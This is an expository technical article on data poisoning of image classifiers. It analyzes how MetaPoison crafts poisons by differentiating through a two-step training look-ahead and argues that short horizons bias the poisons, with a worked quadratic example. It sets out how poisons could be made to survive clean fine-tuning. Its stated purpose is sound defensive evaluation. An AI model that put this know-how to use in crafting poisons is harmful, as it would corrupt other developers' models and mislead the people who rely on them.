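# Short-horizon bias in data poisoning attacks that look only a few training steps ahead

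## Crafting poisons by optimizing through training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the examples that someone else will use to train a machine-learning model, so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker intended. An altered example is a *poison*, and the model trained on the poisoned data is the *victim*. The attacker does not change the training code or the finished model, and does not have to change the inputs that users later give it. Getting poisons into a training set can be easy because developers scrape large image collections from the web. An attacker can post doctored images for a crawler to collect, as Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) point out in *MetaPoison*.

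Some attackers use rules of thumb, such as flipping labels or stamping a small pattern onto a few images. A more systematic attacker asks how a small change to each training image would alter the trained model, and changes the images accordingly. The MetaPoison attack follows the effect of such changes through two training steps, whereas an exact calculation would follow it through all of training, which can take tens of thousands of steps for an image classifier.

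### Goals and limits

In *targeted* poisoning, the attacker wants the victim to give one chosen test image a particular wrong label. Huang and colleagues tried to make networks classify birds as dogs, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They made faint changes to 500 of the 50,000 training images, all of them pictures of dogs that kept the correct label "dog". Networks trained from scratch on this data classified the target birds as dogs more often than not, while accuracy on other images barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

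*Accuracy-degrading* poisoning aims at that overall accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, define the goal as making the victim perform as badly as possible on fresh test images that the attacker has never seen. This is the harder task. When Huang and colleagues turned their method to it, the victims' error rose by only a few percentage points, and they suggest that an objective covering a whole set of images constrains the poisons much more than an objective about one bird. There are goals in between. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, made a classifier of handwritten digits misread 8s as 3s, and the error rate on 8s went from about 20% to about 50% with poisons making up less than 4% of the training data. (Surveys such as Zhao,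 Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also list backdoor attacks, where the wrong answer appears only when the input carries a trigger pattern.)

An attacker who could rewrite the whole dataset could get any result, so researchers impose limits. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a recent survey, lists the usual limits as the number of poisons and the largest change ε that the attacker may make to each. These limits differ too much between papers for success rates to be compared directly. Huang and colleagues typically poison 1% of the data and allow each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, plus a small shift of the colours. Engstrom and colleagues allow 1,000 poisons among 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, but the attacker may turn each poison into any valid image and change its label.

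The attacker must craft the poisons before the victim model is trained, so they train a stand-in, the *surrogate*, and use it to craft them. Even an attacker who fully knows the victim's architecture and training data cannot know its random initial weights or the order of its training examples.

### The attack as a bilevel problem

Write $X_p$ for the poisons, $X_c$ for the clean images around them and θ for the weights of the network, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker's problem is then

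$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p;\ \theta\big),$$

with $X_p$ confined to the permitted changes. This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimization whose objective depends on the result of another optimization.

The right-hand expression is the lower level, the victim's ordinary training, which finds weights that classify the training images well, poisons included. The left-hand expression is the attacker's upper level. The *adversarial loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants, so lower is better for the attacker. In a targeted attack, it measures how far the model is from labeling the chosen bird "dog"; Huang and colleagues use a version that is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. For an accuracy-degrading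 attack, it can be the negative of the average loss on clean held-out images. In both cases the attacker can change $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ only by influencing the weights, and in the targeted attack the chosen bird never enters the training set.

For simple models, the two levels can be reduced to one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) sets up the same problem for a classifier whose training loss has a single minimum, and replaces the lower level with the equations that hold at that minimum. This doesn't work for neural networks, because their training loss has many minima and the weights a network ends up with depend on its initial weights and the batches it is trained on. In practice, $\theta^*(X_p)$ therefore stands for whatever weights the victim has when training stops, and the attacker has to reason about the path training takes.

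### The metagradient as a sum over steps

Training is a chain of small updates. At each step the optimizer takes a batch of images, computes the direction in which the training loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a little way along it:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_{t-1}; X_p), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where α is the learning rate and T the *training length*. Every update is a formula that one can differentiate. If we write successive updates out as one long computation, which is called *unrolling*, the final weights $\theta_T$ become an explicit function of the poisons, and so does the adversarial loss. Its gradient with respect to the poisons is the *metagradient* (older papers call it the hypergradient). It gives, for every pixel of every poison, the direction in which a small change would lower the adversarial loss at the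 end of training. The attacker moves the pixels that way, clips them back to the permitted range and repeats.

The chain rule turns the metagradient into a sum with one term per training step. In the form that Engstrom and colleagues give it,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)}{dX_p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)}{\partial \theta_t}}_{\text{effect on the final loss}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial X_p}\bigg|_{\theta_{t-1}}}_{\text{push at step } t}$$

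The factor on the right is how much changing the poisons moves the weights at step t, with the step's starting weights held fixed. The factor on the left is how much moving the weights at step t changes the adversarial loss after all the remaining steps.

That left factor hides most of the difficulty. A displacement at step t alters the gradient at step t + 1, hence the weights after it, hence the next gradient, and so on to the end. Write $B_t$ for the push at step t and $J_t = \partial\theta_t/\partial\theta_{t-1}$ for the matrix by which step t passes on a displacement that it inherits. For a run of three steps the sum is

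$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_3)^{\top}\,\big(\,B_3 + J_3 B_2 + J_3 J_2 B_1\,\big).$$

The poison's change to the weights in the last step is added directly to the final weights. Its change in the first step passes through two more training steps, which may shrink it, change its direction or leave it nearly the same.

In MetaPoison, the victims train on 50,000 images in batches of 125, so one pass through the data (an *epoch*) takes 400 steps and the full 200 epochs take 80,000. Each poison appears in one batch per epoch, so it directly changes the weights at only 200 of those steps. A change made in the first epoch is followed by at least 79,600 more updates before the victim classifies the bird.

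### Why attackers cut the sum short

The efficient way to evaluate such a sum is reverse-mode differentiation, the same procedure that computes ordinary gradients in deep learning. It starts with the adversarial loss at $\theta_T$ and works back one step at a time. Going back through step t requires $J_t$ and $B_t$, which both depend on the weights at that step, so the attacker must store the past training states or be able to recover them. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, put the memory required at the number of weights times the number of steps. For example, storing 80,000 states of a network with a million four-byte weights would take 320 gigabytes. Naive use of standard software takes far more memory, because it saves the intermediate results of every arithmetic operation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that it would need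 terabytes even for MNIST, a toy problem of recognizing handwritten digits.

One can also run the calculation forwards, tracking the derivative of every weight with respect to every input, so that past states aren't needed. According to Shaban and colleagues, this multiplies the running time by the number of inputs. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images have 1,536,000 pixel values, too many for this method to be practical. Other methods save only some of the states and recompute the rest, or run training backwards to recover them. These use less memory but take longer.

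Time is also a constraint, because the metagradient has to be recomputed whenever the poisons change. The regression attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) retrains its model after each poison update, which is practical because its models are small. Huang and colleagues update their poisons 60 times. Unrolling a complete run for each update would have taken 4.8 million training steps for a single surrogate, and differentiating through a step takes more computation than the step itself. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled 60 to 200 iterations, but on training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples.

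### Horizon and truncation

The *horizon*, K, is the number of training steps that the attacker differentiates through. MetaPoison uses a K of 2, while the full training length, T, is 80,000 steps. Attackers can use a short horizon in two quite different ways, which are easy to confuse because both are called K-step methods. In the diagrams below, a double line marks a step that the attacker differentiates through, and a single line marks a step that the attacker only runs.

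*Look-ahead truncation* starts from a checkpoint, a surrogate trained to some step s. The attacker runs K more training steps with the poisons in the data, measures the adversarial loss after the last one, and differentiates back to the checkpoint. MetaPoison does this from checkpoints at many stages of training.

```
θ(0) ─── ... ─── θ(s) ═══ θ(s+1) ═══ θ(s+2)   . . . . .   θ(T)


│                (never reached)
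                                adversarial loss
```

*Backward truncation*, which Shaban and colleagues analyze, runs all T training steps and measures the adversarial loss on the fully trained model, but backpropagates through only the last K steps.

```
θ(0) ─── θ(1) ─── ... ─── θ(T−2) ═══ θ(T−1) ═══ θ(T)


│


adversarial loss
```

In terms of the sum, backward truncation evaluates the right loss and keeps the last K terms exactly, but drops every earlier push. Look-ahead truncation can include pushes from any stage of training, but it evaluates them using a loss measured K steps later, on a model that may be far from fully trained, and omits all the matrices J that would have carried them to the end. Backward truncation is poorly suited to poisoning, although it seems more faithful to the full sum. The last two batches of a CIFAR-10 run hold 250 images, so nearly all of the 500 poisons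 would get no gradient. Shaban and colleagues intended it for other uses, mainly tuning settings that can enter every step of training.

Either way, the attacker optimizes a substitute for the real objective. *Short-horizon bias* is the systematic error that comes from optimizing the effect after K steps when the effect after T steps is what matters. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, which studied the automatic tuning of learning rates. They found that tuning for the lowest loss after 100 steps picks learning rates that are several orders of magnitude too small for full training. Their result doesn't establish how large the error is for poisons, but a similar problem could arise, because the pixel changes that help the attacker most after two steps may not be the ones that help most after 80,000.

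### Why defenders should care

Defenders cannot try every possible poison, so they usually test a defense by running known attacks against it and counting how many succeed. Weak attacks make this test unreliable. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system, which gives a worst-case estimate of the damage. That estimate also assumes that the attacker optimizes well. If the poisons fail because the attacker's gradient pointed the wrong way, even a defense that does nothing would pass the test.

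In a spam-filtering experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues found a small neural network more resilient to poisoning than linear classifiers (its error reached 25%, while theirs reached 30%). Huang and colleagues quote them as concluding that neural networks are "more resilient" in general. Three years later, MetaPoison produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 40 to 90% of attempts with 1% of the data poisoned. Because MetaPoison's attack was targeted and the earlier conclusion rested mainly on overall error, this result is at best a partial refutation.

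Engstrom and colleagues strengthened attacks on overall accuracy by differentiating through the entire training run. In their setup, the strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while theirs lowered it from 92% to 78% with the same budget. Gradient Cancelling had caused a larger drop in its original paper, and Engstrom and colleagues attributed the difference to their own requirement that every poison be a valid image. Its weaker result was not due to a short horizon, because Gradient Cancelling doesn't unroll training. It first finds a badly performing model, then looks for poisons that would make training settle on that model.

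## How MetaPoison looks two steps ahead

A MetaPoison attacker keeps a group of surrogates at different stages of training. In each round of crafting, the attacker trains a copy of every surrogate on poisoned data for two steps, measures how close the copies are to labeling the target bird "dog", and adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring the copies closer to that label. Huang and colleagues used 24 surrogates and 60 rounds, which they call crafting steps. They needed several surrogates because an attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights or how far its training will have progressed when a poison appears in a batch. The extra surrogates don't extend the look-ahead, which is two steps in every copy.

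### One crafting step

Before crafting begins, the attacker chooses the images to poison and trains the 24 surrogates on clean data, each from its own random initial weights. Surrogate 1 gets one epoch of training, surrogate 2 gets two, and so on up to 24. A crafting step then runs as follows:

1. Copy the weights of each surrogate, so that the look-ahead leaves the surrogate itself alone.
2. Train each copy for K = 2 steps on data that includes the poisons.
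3. Measure the adversarial loss of each copy on the target image.
4. Average the 24 losses and differentiate the average back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons.
5. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clip them back to the permitted range.
6. Discard the copies and train each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. If a surrogate has come to the end of its range of epochs, give it new random weights and start it again from epoch 0.

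Write $g(\theta, X_p)$ for the gradient of the training loss at weights θ when the poisons are in the data. For one surrogate with current weights $\theta_0$, the two-step update is then

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\, g(\theta_0, X_p), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\, g(\theta_1, X_p),$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

where α is the surrogate's learning rate (0.1) and β sets how far the pixels move. The subscripts count from the start of the look-ahead, so $\theta_0$ may be a network that has already trained for 20 epochs. With the pushes B and the matrices J defined earlier, the gradient in the last line is

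$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)^{\top}\,\big(\,B_2 + J_2 B_1\,\big).$$

The change a poison makes to the weights at the first step passes through the second update before the loss is computed, while the change it makes at the second step affects the loss directly. So a two-step look-ahead follows a poison's effect through at most one further training step.

In the formula, each step uses the whole training set, but the surrogates train on batches of 125 images. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch contains 1.25 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of the batches contain none. The attacker therefore goes through a whole epoch, runs a look-ahead on each batch that contains poisons, and stores the gradient for each of those poisons. The attacker updates the pixels only at the end of the epoch, when every poison has a gradient from every surrogate.

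The code that Huang and colleagues released departs from the formula in a way that matters for the horizon. In *meta.py*, the file that builds the look-ahead, the attacker's loss is an average over all the unrolled steps instead of the loss after the last one. The file also stops gradients from reaching the poisons through any step except the first. With two look-ahead steps, the gradient becomes

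$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)^{\top} + \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)^{\top} J_2\big)\,B_1.$$

This measures the effect of a single exposure to each poison, once right after the exposure and once a step later. It is closer to the victim's training than the formula is in one respect, since each image appears only once per epoch. But it also shortens the horizon slightly, because half of the weight falls on the loss after one step.

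MetaPoison updates the pixels with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the gradient by its recent size. The learning rate starts at 200 and is divided by ten every 20 crafting steps. No pixel may move by more than 8 in either direction, so the early updates probably push most pixels to one end of the permitted range, and only the sign of the gradient at each pixel matters much. If this is right, a two-step metagradient that is wrong only in its overall size does the attacker little harm. The damage would come from pixels where the two-step and 80,000-step metagradients have opposite signs.

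### Surrogates of different ages

A simpler attack would train one network and craft the poisons at the same time. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted this way fit the weights of the last epochs and lose their ability to steer freshly initialized networks. This is a serious flaw because every victim here starts from fresh weights.

Staggering includes networks at many stages of training in every update. A pixel change that helps against a network after two epochs but hurts against one after 20 largely cancels out in the average, leaving changes that help at most stages. Reinitialization similarly varies the starting weights. If the attacker kept reusing the same 24 initial networks, the poisons could come to depend on their peculiarities, so each surrogate restarts from new initial weights when it reaches the end of its range.

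Huang and colleagues tested both the ensemble and reinitialization. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate failed. Success rose as they added surrogates and leveled off at around 24, so they used 24. The evidence for reinitialization is weaker. Poisons succeeded against 51% of victims when the surrogates' initializations were fixed, and 60% when the surrogates were reinitialized. Huang and colleagues call this improvement modest but significant, over 100 victim training runs. But if each figure comes from 100 independent victims, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. They had also told the paper's reviewers that an ensemble with fixed initializations does not suffice for a successful attack, yet the 51% result shows that such an ensemble accounts for much of the attack's success. This isn't surprising, because 24 fixed initializations already provide a lot of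 variety.

The surrogates are also early in their training. The algorithm spreads their starting epochs evenly over the range they train through, so starting epochs of 1 to 24 imply a range of 24 epochs, while the victims train for 200. On this reading, the attacker tries the poisons only on networks from the first eighth of training and never on anything like the finished model. Victims also cut their learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, and the look-aheads include no such cuts.

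The surrogates also follow a different training path from the victim's. They train on clean data, and poisons enter only in the temporary copies. Huang and colleagues also tried training the surrogates on the poisoned images, but they say in an earlier version of the paper, submitted to ICLR 2020, that clean training worked better in practice. They give no figures. At epoch 20, the poisons have therefore had no effect on a surrogate's weights, whereas a victim has already trained on every poison 20 times. The exact metagradient would evaluate each push along the victim's poisoned path, but MetaPoison evaluates it along a nearby clean path. This is a reasonable approximation as long as the poisons change the weights only a little.

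### Cost and results

Huang and colleagues calculate that MetaPoison needs 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison. This is the product of 2 unrolled steps, a factor of 2 for differentiating back through them, 60 crafting steps, and 24 surrogates. An older attack they compared it with needed 12,000 passes. Crafting 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours, and crafting 5,000 took only 8, presumably because one look-ahead gives a gradient for every poison in the batch.

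The count of passes leaves out the substantial work of training the surrogates. Advancing 24 surrogates by one epoch at each of 60 crafting steps takes 1,440 epochs, or more than seven complete victim runs. A reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked whether the 6 GPU-hours included this training. Huang and colleagues did not settle the question in their reply, but they pointed out that an attacker can train the surrogates once, save checkpoints and reuse them for other targets. By then they had changed their code to use stored checkpoints, and they reported no loss of attack success.

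The older attack was feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker alters a training image until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. This requires a network whose representations are already known and will not change much, so it suits a victim who fine-tunes a pretrained model on poisoned data. (In clean fine-tuning, the poisoned data comes first instead.) MetaPoison did far better under the same conditions. It succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, although both attacks in this comparison also blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity.

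Victims that train from scratch are harder to attack, and no earlier attack had succeeded against them with poisons that look unaltered and keep their correct labels. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues crafted poisons against ten target images and trained six victims on each set. They counted a success only when a victim gave the target the exact label the attacker wanted. With 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate reached 90%. A single altered dog image was occasionally enough for the attack to succeed against ResNet20, a small residual network.

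The poisons also worked on victims that differed from the surrogates. Changing the batch size or learning rate weakened the attack only somewhat, as did randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Poisons crafted on a six-layer convolutional network succeeded 87% of the time against VGG13, which lacks the surrogate's normalization layers. But poisons crafted on VGG13 did much worse against ResNet20 than poisons crafted on ResNet20 did against VGG13. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service whose customers can't see its architecture or training procedure. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of attempts succeeded.

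Success fell when the attacker poisoned more than 5% of the data, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large set of poisons can overfit the surrogates' particular training paths. They also found that 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 poisons crafted as a set of 500. So the poisons don't seem to depend much on one another, which fits with how the attacker computes their gradients, mostly one or two at a time in separate batches. When Huang and colleagues compared different numbers of poisons, they drew all of them from the same set of 5,000.

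### The case for a short look-ahead

A reviewer found it counter-intuitive that unrolling more steps did not produce better poisons, because the gradient should get closer to the true one with more steps. Huang and colleagues defended unrolling two steps (K = 2) partly in the paper and partly in their reply to the reviewers. In the reply, they also cited their sweep over K, which showed little gain beyond two steps.

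MetaPoison's most practical argument for looking only two steps ahead is that it saves computation. The number of passes grows in proportion to K, the number of steps unrolled, so differentiating through all 80,000 steps on the same schedule would take 230 million passes per poison instead of 5,760. The paper also cites the memory that a full unroll would need.

MetaPoison also expects long unrolls to be numerically unstable, citing work by Maclaurin and colleagues, who found this kind of instability even on convex problems. The full metagradient multiplies together as many as 80,000 of the matrices J. If each one stretched a displacement by a tenth of a percent, the product would stretch it by a factor of about 10³⁴, and if each one shrank it by a tenth of a percent, the product would shrink it to almost nothing. An exploding gradient is useless for adjusting pixels, but a vanishing one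 is less clearly a fault, because a push that training really erases should contribute nothing to the sum.

MetaPoison's theoretical argument uses a theorem by Shaban and colleagues, who proved that the error of a truncated gradient falls exponentially as the number of steps, K, grows. The paper concludes that a few steps already give a good approximation. However, the theorem is about backward truncation, and it holds only under certain conditions on the training problem.

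Finally, Huang and colleagues argue that an exact gradient might be worse for the attacker than an approximate one. Poisons optimized through one complete training run, with its particular initial weights and batch order, may work only in that run. Huang and colleagues cite work on hyperparameter tuning by Franceschi and colleagues, in which solving a bilevel problem exactly led to overfitting and a short unroll acted as mild regularization. Overfitting is a greater concern for a poisoning attacker than for someone tuning their own model, because the victim's run is sure to differ from the surrogate's.

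The last two arguments are in tension. A two-step gradient close to the exact one should overfit in much the same way, and if it overfits less because it differs from the exact one, the theorem doesn't justify using it. The failure of poisons crafted on a single surrogate shows that overfitting is a real danger, but not that a short horizon is the solution. An attacker could instead average full-length gradients over many surrogates with different initial weights, though the main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

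The reviewers were only partly persuaded. One granted that limiting the inner steps and randomizing the surrogates seemed to produce poisons that generalize better than those from fully solving the bilevel problem, but wanted more justification for this. The reviewer who had asked about longer unrolls called the method's impact "more practical than fundamental". Both comments are fair, since the paper's main achievement was a working attack.

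### Many starting times, one short horizon

The attacker looks only two steps ahead from each of the 24 surrogates, even though the surrogates are spread over 24 epochs of training. In the sketch below, which is not to scale, double lines again mark the steps that the attacker differentiates through.

```
surrogate 1    ──══
surrogate 8    ─────────══
surrogate 16   ─────────────────══
surrogate 24   ─────────────────────────══

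victim         ───────────────────────────────── . . . ─────  θ(T)
```

Each surrogate shows what a poison does within two steps of a particular point in training. Together, the 24 surrogates give the attacker a good estimate of the average two-step effect over those points. More surrogates would make the estimate less noisy, but it would still cover only two steps. If a pixel change lowers the adversarial loss for two steps but raises it after a thousand, the change will look beneficial on every surrogate, and therefore on average.

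In the ICLR version, Huang and colleagues explain why two steps might be enough. They observe that a look-ahead lowers the adversarial loss only slightly, while the loss at the end of the victim's training is much lower, and they attribute this to small nudges that add up over the epochs. The victim trains on each poison 200 times, so even a weak push in the right direction could greatly change how it classifies the target bird.

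How far it carries depends on what happens between one exposure and the next. Suppose that every exposure to a poison moves the victim by the same small amount d toward the wrong label, and that a fraction r of the accumulated movement survives the 400 steps until the poison comes round again. After 200 exposures, the total is

$$d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{199}) = d\,\frac{1 - r^{200}}{1 - r}.$$

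With r = 0.5 the total is 2d, and with r = 0.99 it is about 87d. Real training is messier because the pushes vary in size and interact. But two poisons with the same d and these two values of r could look alike after two steps, even though one would eventually move the victim more than forty times as far as the other.

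## What a short horizon leaves out of the gradient

How much of a weight change survives later training depends on its direction in weight space. In a *steep* direction, the training loss curves sharply, so a displacement raises the loss and the next few steps pull the weights back. In a *flat* direction, the loss hardly changes, and training may need thousands of steps to undo the same displacement. Most pixel changes move the weights in both steep and flat directions. To choose among pixel changes, the attacker needs to know which part of the movement will last, and two steps of look-ahead give very little information about that.

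### The exact gradient and the two-step gradient

With the pushes $B_t$ and the step matrices $J_t$ defined earlier, the full metagradient is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, B_t .$$

A K-step look-ahead from a checkpoint at step s gives

$$\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+K} \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{s+K})^{\top}\, J_{s+K} \cdots J_{t+1}\, B_t .$$

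Take the push at step s + 1 and MetaPoison's K of 2. Its contribution to each gradient is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:}\quad & \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\,\big[\,J_T \cdots J_{s+3}\,\big]\; J_{s+2}\, B_{s+1} \\
\text{two-step:}\quad & \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{s+2})^{\top}\; J_{s+2}\, B_{s+1}
\end{aligned}$$

Both lines contain the same push and the same matrix for the next step, except that MetaPoison evaluates them along a clean training path. The two-step line lacks the product in square brackets. For a surrogate at the end of epoch 20, s is 8,000, and the missing product contains 71,998 matrices. The two-step line also takes the gradient of the adversarial loss at $\theta_{s+2}$, where the network's prediction for the target bird may still be uncertain, instead of at the end of training, when the prediction has usually settled.

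Dropping the product does harm because the product scales different directions by different factors. If it scaled them all equally, dropping it would do little harm, since only the size of the gradient would be wrong. If the training loss has a constant curvature h in some direction, each step multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 − αh, and n steps multiply it by (1 − αh)ⁿ. At MetaPoison's learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a factor of 0.9 per step and a curvature of 0.01 gives 0.999. After two steps, 81% of the displacement remains in the high-curvature direction and 99.8% in the low-curvature one, a fairly small difference. After the 400 steps of an epoch, almost none remains in the high-curvature direction and 67% remains in the low-curvature one.

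### A quadratic example with two directions

A small calculation shows what this can cost the attacker. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of a real network. Suppose there are only two weights, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and both start at the minimum of the clean training loss. The poisons add a constant push $z = (z_1, z_2)$ to the gradient at every step, so each weight follows

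$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,(h x - z), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x_n = \frac{1 - (1 - 0.1h)^n}{h}\, z$$

after n steps. The attacker may choose the direction of z but not its length, which is 1. The payoff is $10x_1 + x_2$, so the chosen bird's label depends ten times as strongly on the steep weight as on the flat one.

The best push for a given n puts its effort where the payoff per unit of push is highest:

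| Steps | Payoff per unit of steep push | Payoff per unit of flat push | Best push (steep, flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.20 | (0.995, 0.105) |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.00 | (0.989, 0.151) |
| 100 | 10.00 | 9.52 | (0.724, 0.690) |

Over two steps, the weights move almost equally far per unit of push (0.19 and 0.20), so the attacker puts nearly all of the push into the steep direction, where moving the weight helps the attack more. The steep weight stops moving well before step 100, because the pull of the training loss balances the push. By step 100, the flat weight has moved nearly ten times as far and is still moving. An attacker who plans for 100 steps therefore divides the push almost evenly between the two directions.

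The next table compares the two pushes in four situations. Each figure is the push's payoff as a share of the highest payoff that any push of length 1 could reach in that situation.

| Situation | Push chosen for 2 steps | Push chosen for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Victim stops after 10 steps | 99.9% | 82% |
| Victim trains for 100 steps | 79% | 100% |
| Victim trains for 5,000 steps | 20% | 76% |
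| 100 poisoned steps, then 100 clean steps | 10% | 69% |

If the victim stops early, the flat weight hasn't had time to move, so the short-sighted attacker loses almost nothing. The long-sighted attacker does worse because it spent effort on movement that never happens. Clean fine-tuning, by contrast, favors the long-sighted attacker. It removes half of a steep displacement in about seven steps but takes about 690 to remove half of a flat one. A hundred clean steps therefore reduce the payoff of the two-step push from 10.9 to 0.9 (a 92% loss) and that of the 100-step push from 13.8 to 5.9 (a 57% loss).

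This suggests two predictions for real attacks, which later sections compare with the evidence. A short horizon should weaken the attack only slightly if the victim stops training early, but a lot if the victim goes on to train on clean data. A defender who tested clean fine-tuning only against short-horizon poisons would therefore overestimate how well it works.

The second prediction depends on the payoff. If the label depended equally on both weights, the two-step push would still reach 79% after 100 steps, but after clean fine-tuning it would keep 72% of the best payoff instead of 10%. A very large gap therefore requires the target's label to depend mainly on steep directions. This assumption is plausible for a bird that resembles the training images, because a small movement in a steep direction changes the network's outputs on such images.

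The example also shows how a pixel's change can end up with the wrong sign. If brightening a pixel pushes the steep weight by +1 and the flat weight by −2, the payoff rises by 1.5 over two steps, so the attacker brightens it. Over 100 steps, brightening it lowers the payoff by 9, even though the two-step push as a whole still helps the attacker.

Lengthening the horizon a little barely changes the result. A push chosen for two steps reaches 79% of the best payoff after 100 steps, and a push chosen for ten reaches 82%, but one chosen for 50 reaches 95%. An attacker who tried only values of K from 2 to 10 might wrongly conclude that the horizon doesn't matter.

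### Noise, changing curvature and nonlinearity

The example leaves out the noise of batch training. This makes no difference here because the updates and the payoff are both linear, so random errors that average to zero don't change the average payoff. The errors could matter in a real network, where neither is linear. A poison's effect on the weights depends on their current values, and the label flips at a threshold, beyond which increasing the payoff doesn't help the attacker.

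The example also assumes that a poison can push the weights as hard in flat directions as in steep ones. A poison acts through the loss on its own image, so its push is probably weak in directions where moving the weights hardly changes the network's output on that image. This would reduce the advantage of planning further ahead.

The assumption of constant, positive curvature is more serious, because it means that training can only shrink a displacement. A whole training run multiplies a displacement by the product of all the step matrices, which is too large to compute for an image classifier of ordinary size. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed it exactly for a very small network, which had 4,810 weights and learned to recognize small images of handwritten digits over 25 epochs. They split the product into directions,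 each with a singular value, the factor by which the whole run stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial weights in that direction.

About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left changes in those directions almost intact. The smallest 750 or so were below 1, as in the quadratic example. The largest 500 or so were above 1, some by orders of magnitude. A convex loss with a stable learning rate can't produce values above 1, so they come from the non-convex shape of a real network's loss.

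The 3,000 untouched directions are probably of little use in a targeted attack, even though changes along them should last. When Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights along these directions, the network's predictions hardly changed on ordinary test digits, but they did change on white noise and on digits with inverted colours. The target bird is an ordinary test image, so the flat directions that matter to this attacker are those that have some effect on ordinary images and a curvature low enough that training corrects changes along them slowly. The untouched directions would matter more to an attacker whose target looked nothing like the training data.

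The two-step estimate gives too little weight to displacements along the 500 magnified directions, which later training would amplify. Training also turns these displacements somewhat, and turning a displacement can reverse its effect on the target. However, an attacker could not exploit the largest amplification reliably even with the exact gradient. When Belrose and Scherlis changed the initial weights along the most magnified direction, the exact derivative stopped predicting the result at a change somewhere between 0.1 and 1. Along a typical untouched direction, it stayed accurate for changes up to 1,000, the largest they tried.

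Their network is tiny, and their product covers only displacements made at the start of training. A displacement at epoch 20 or 100 passes through fewer steps, on a different part of the loss surface. The result shows that real training has directions other than the shrinking ones in the quadratic example, but not how many of each kind MetaPoison's victim networks have.

### Short horizons and learning rates

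In the learning-rate tuning that gave short-horizon bias its name, the cause is partly the same as for poisons and partly different. Wu and colleagues analyzed it with a *noisy quadratic*, a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum jumps to a new random position at every step. The jumps stand in for the differences between batches. With curvature $h_i$ in direction i and jumps of variance $\sigma_i^2$ around a true minimum at zero, the expected loss is

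$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_i]^2 + \mathbb{V}[\theta_i] + \sigma_i^2\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the square of the average distance left to the minimum. The second is the variance of the weight, which fluctuates because the minimum it follows keeps moving. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the average distance by $1 - \alpha h_i$ and changes the variance to $(1 - \alpha h_i)^2\,\mathbb{V}[\theta_i] + (\alpha h_i \sigma_i)^2$. A high learning rate reduces the distance faster but adds more variance.

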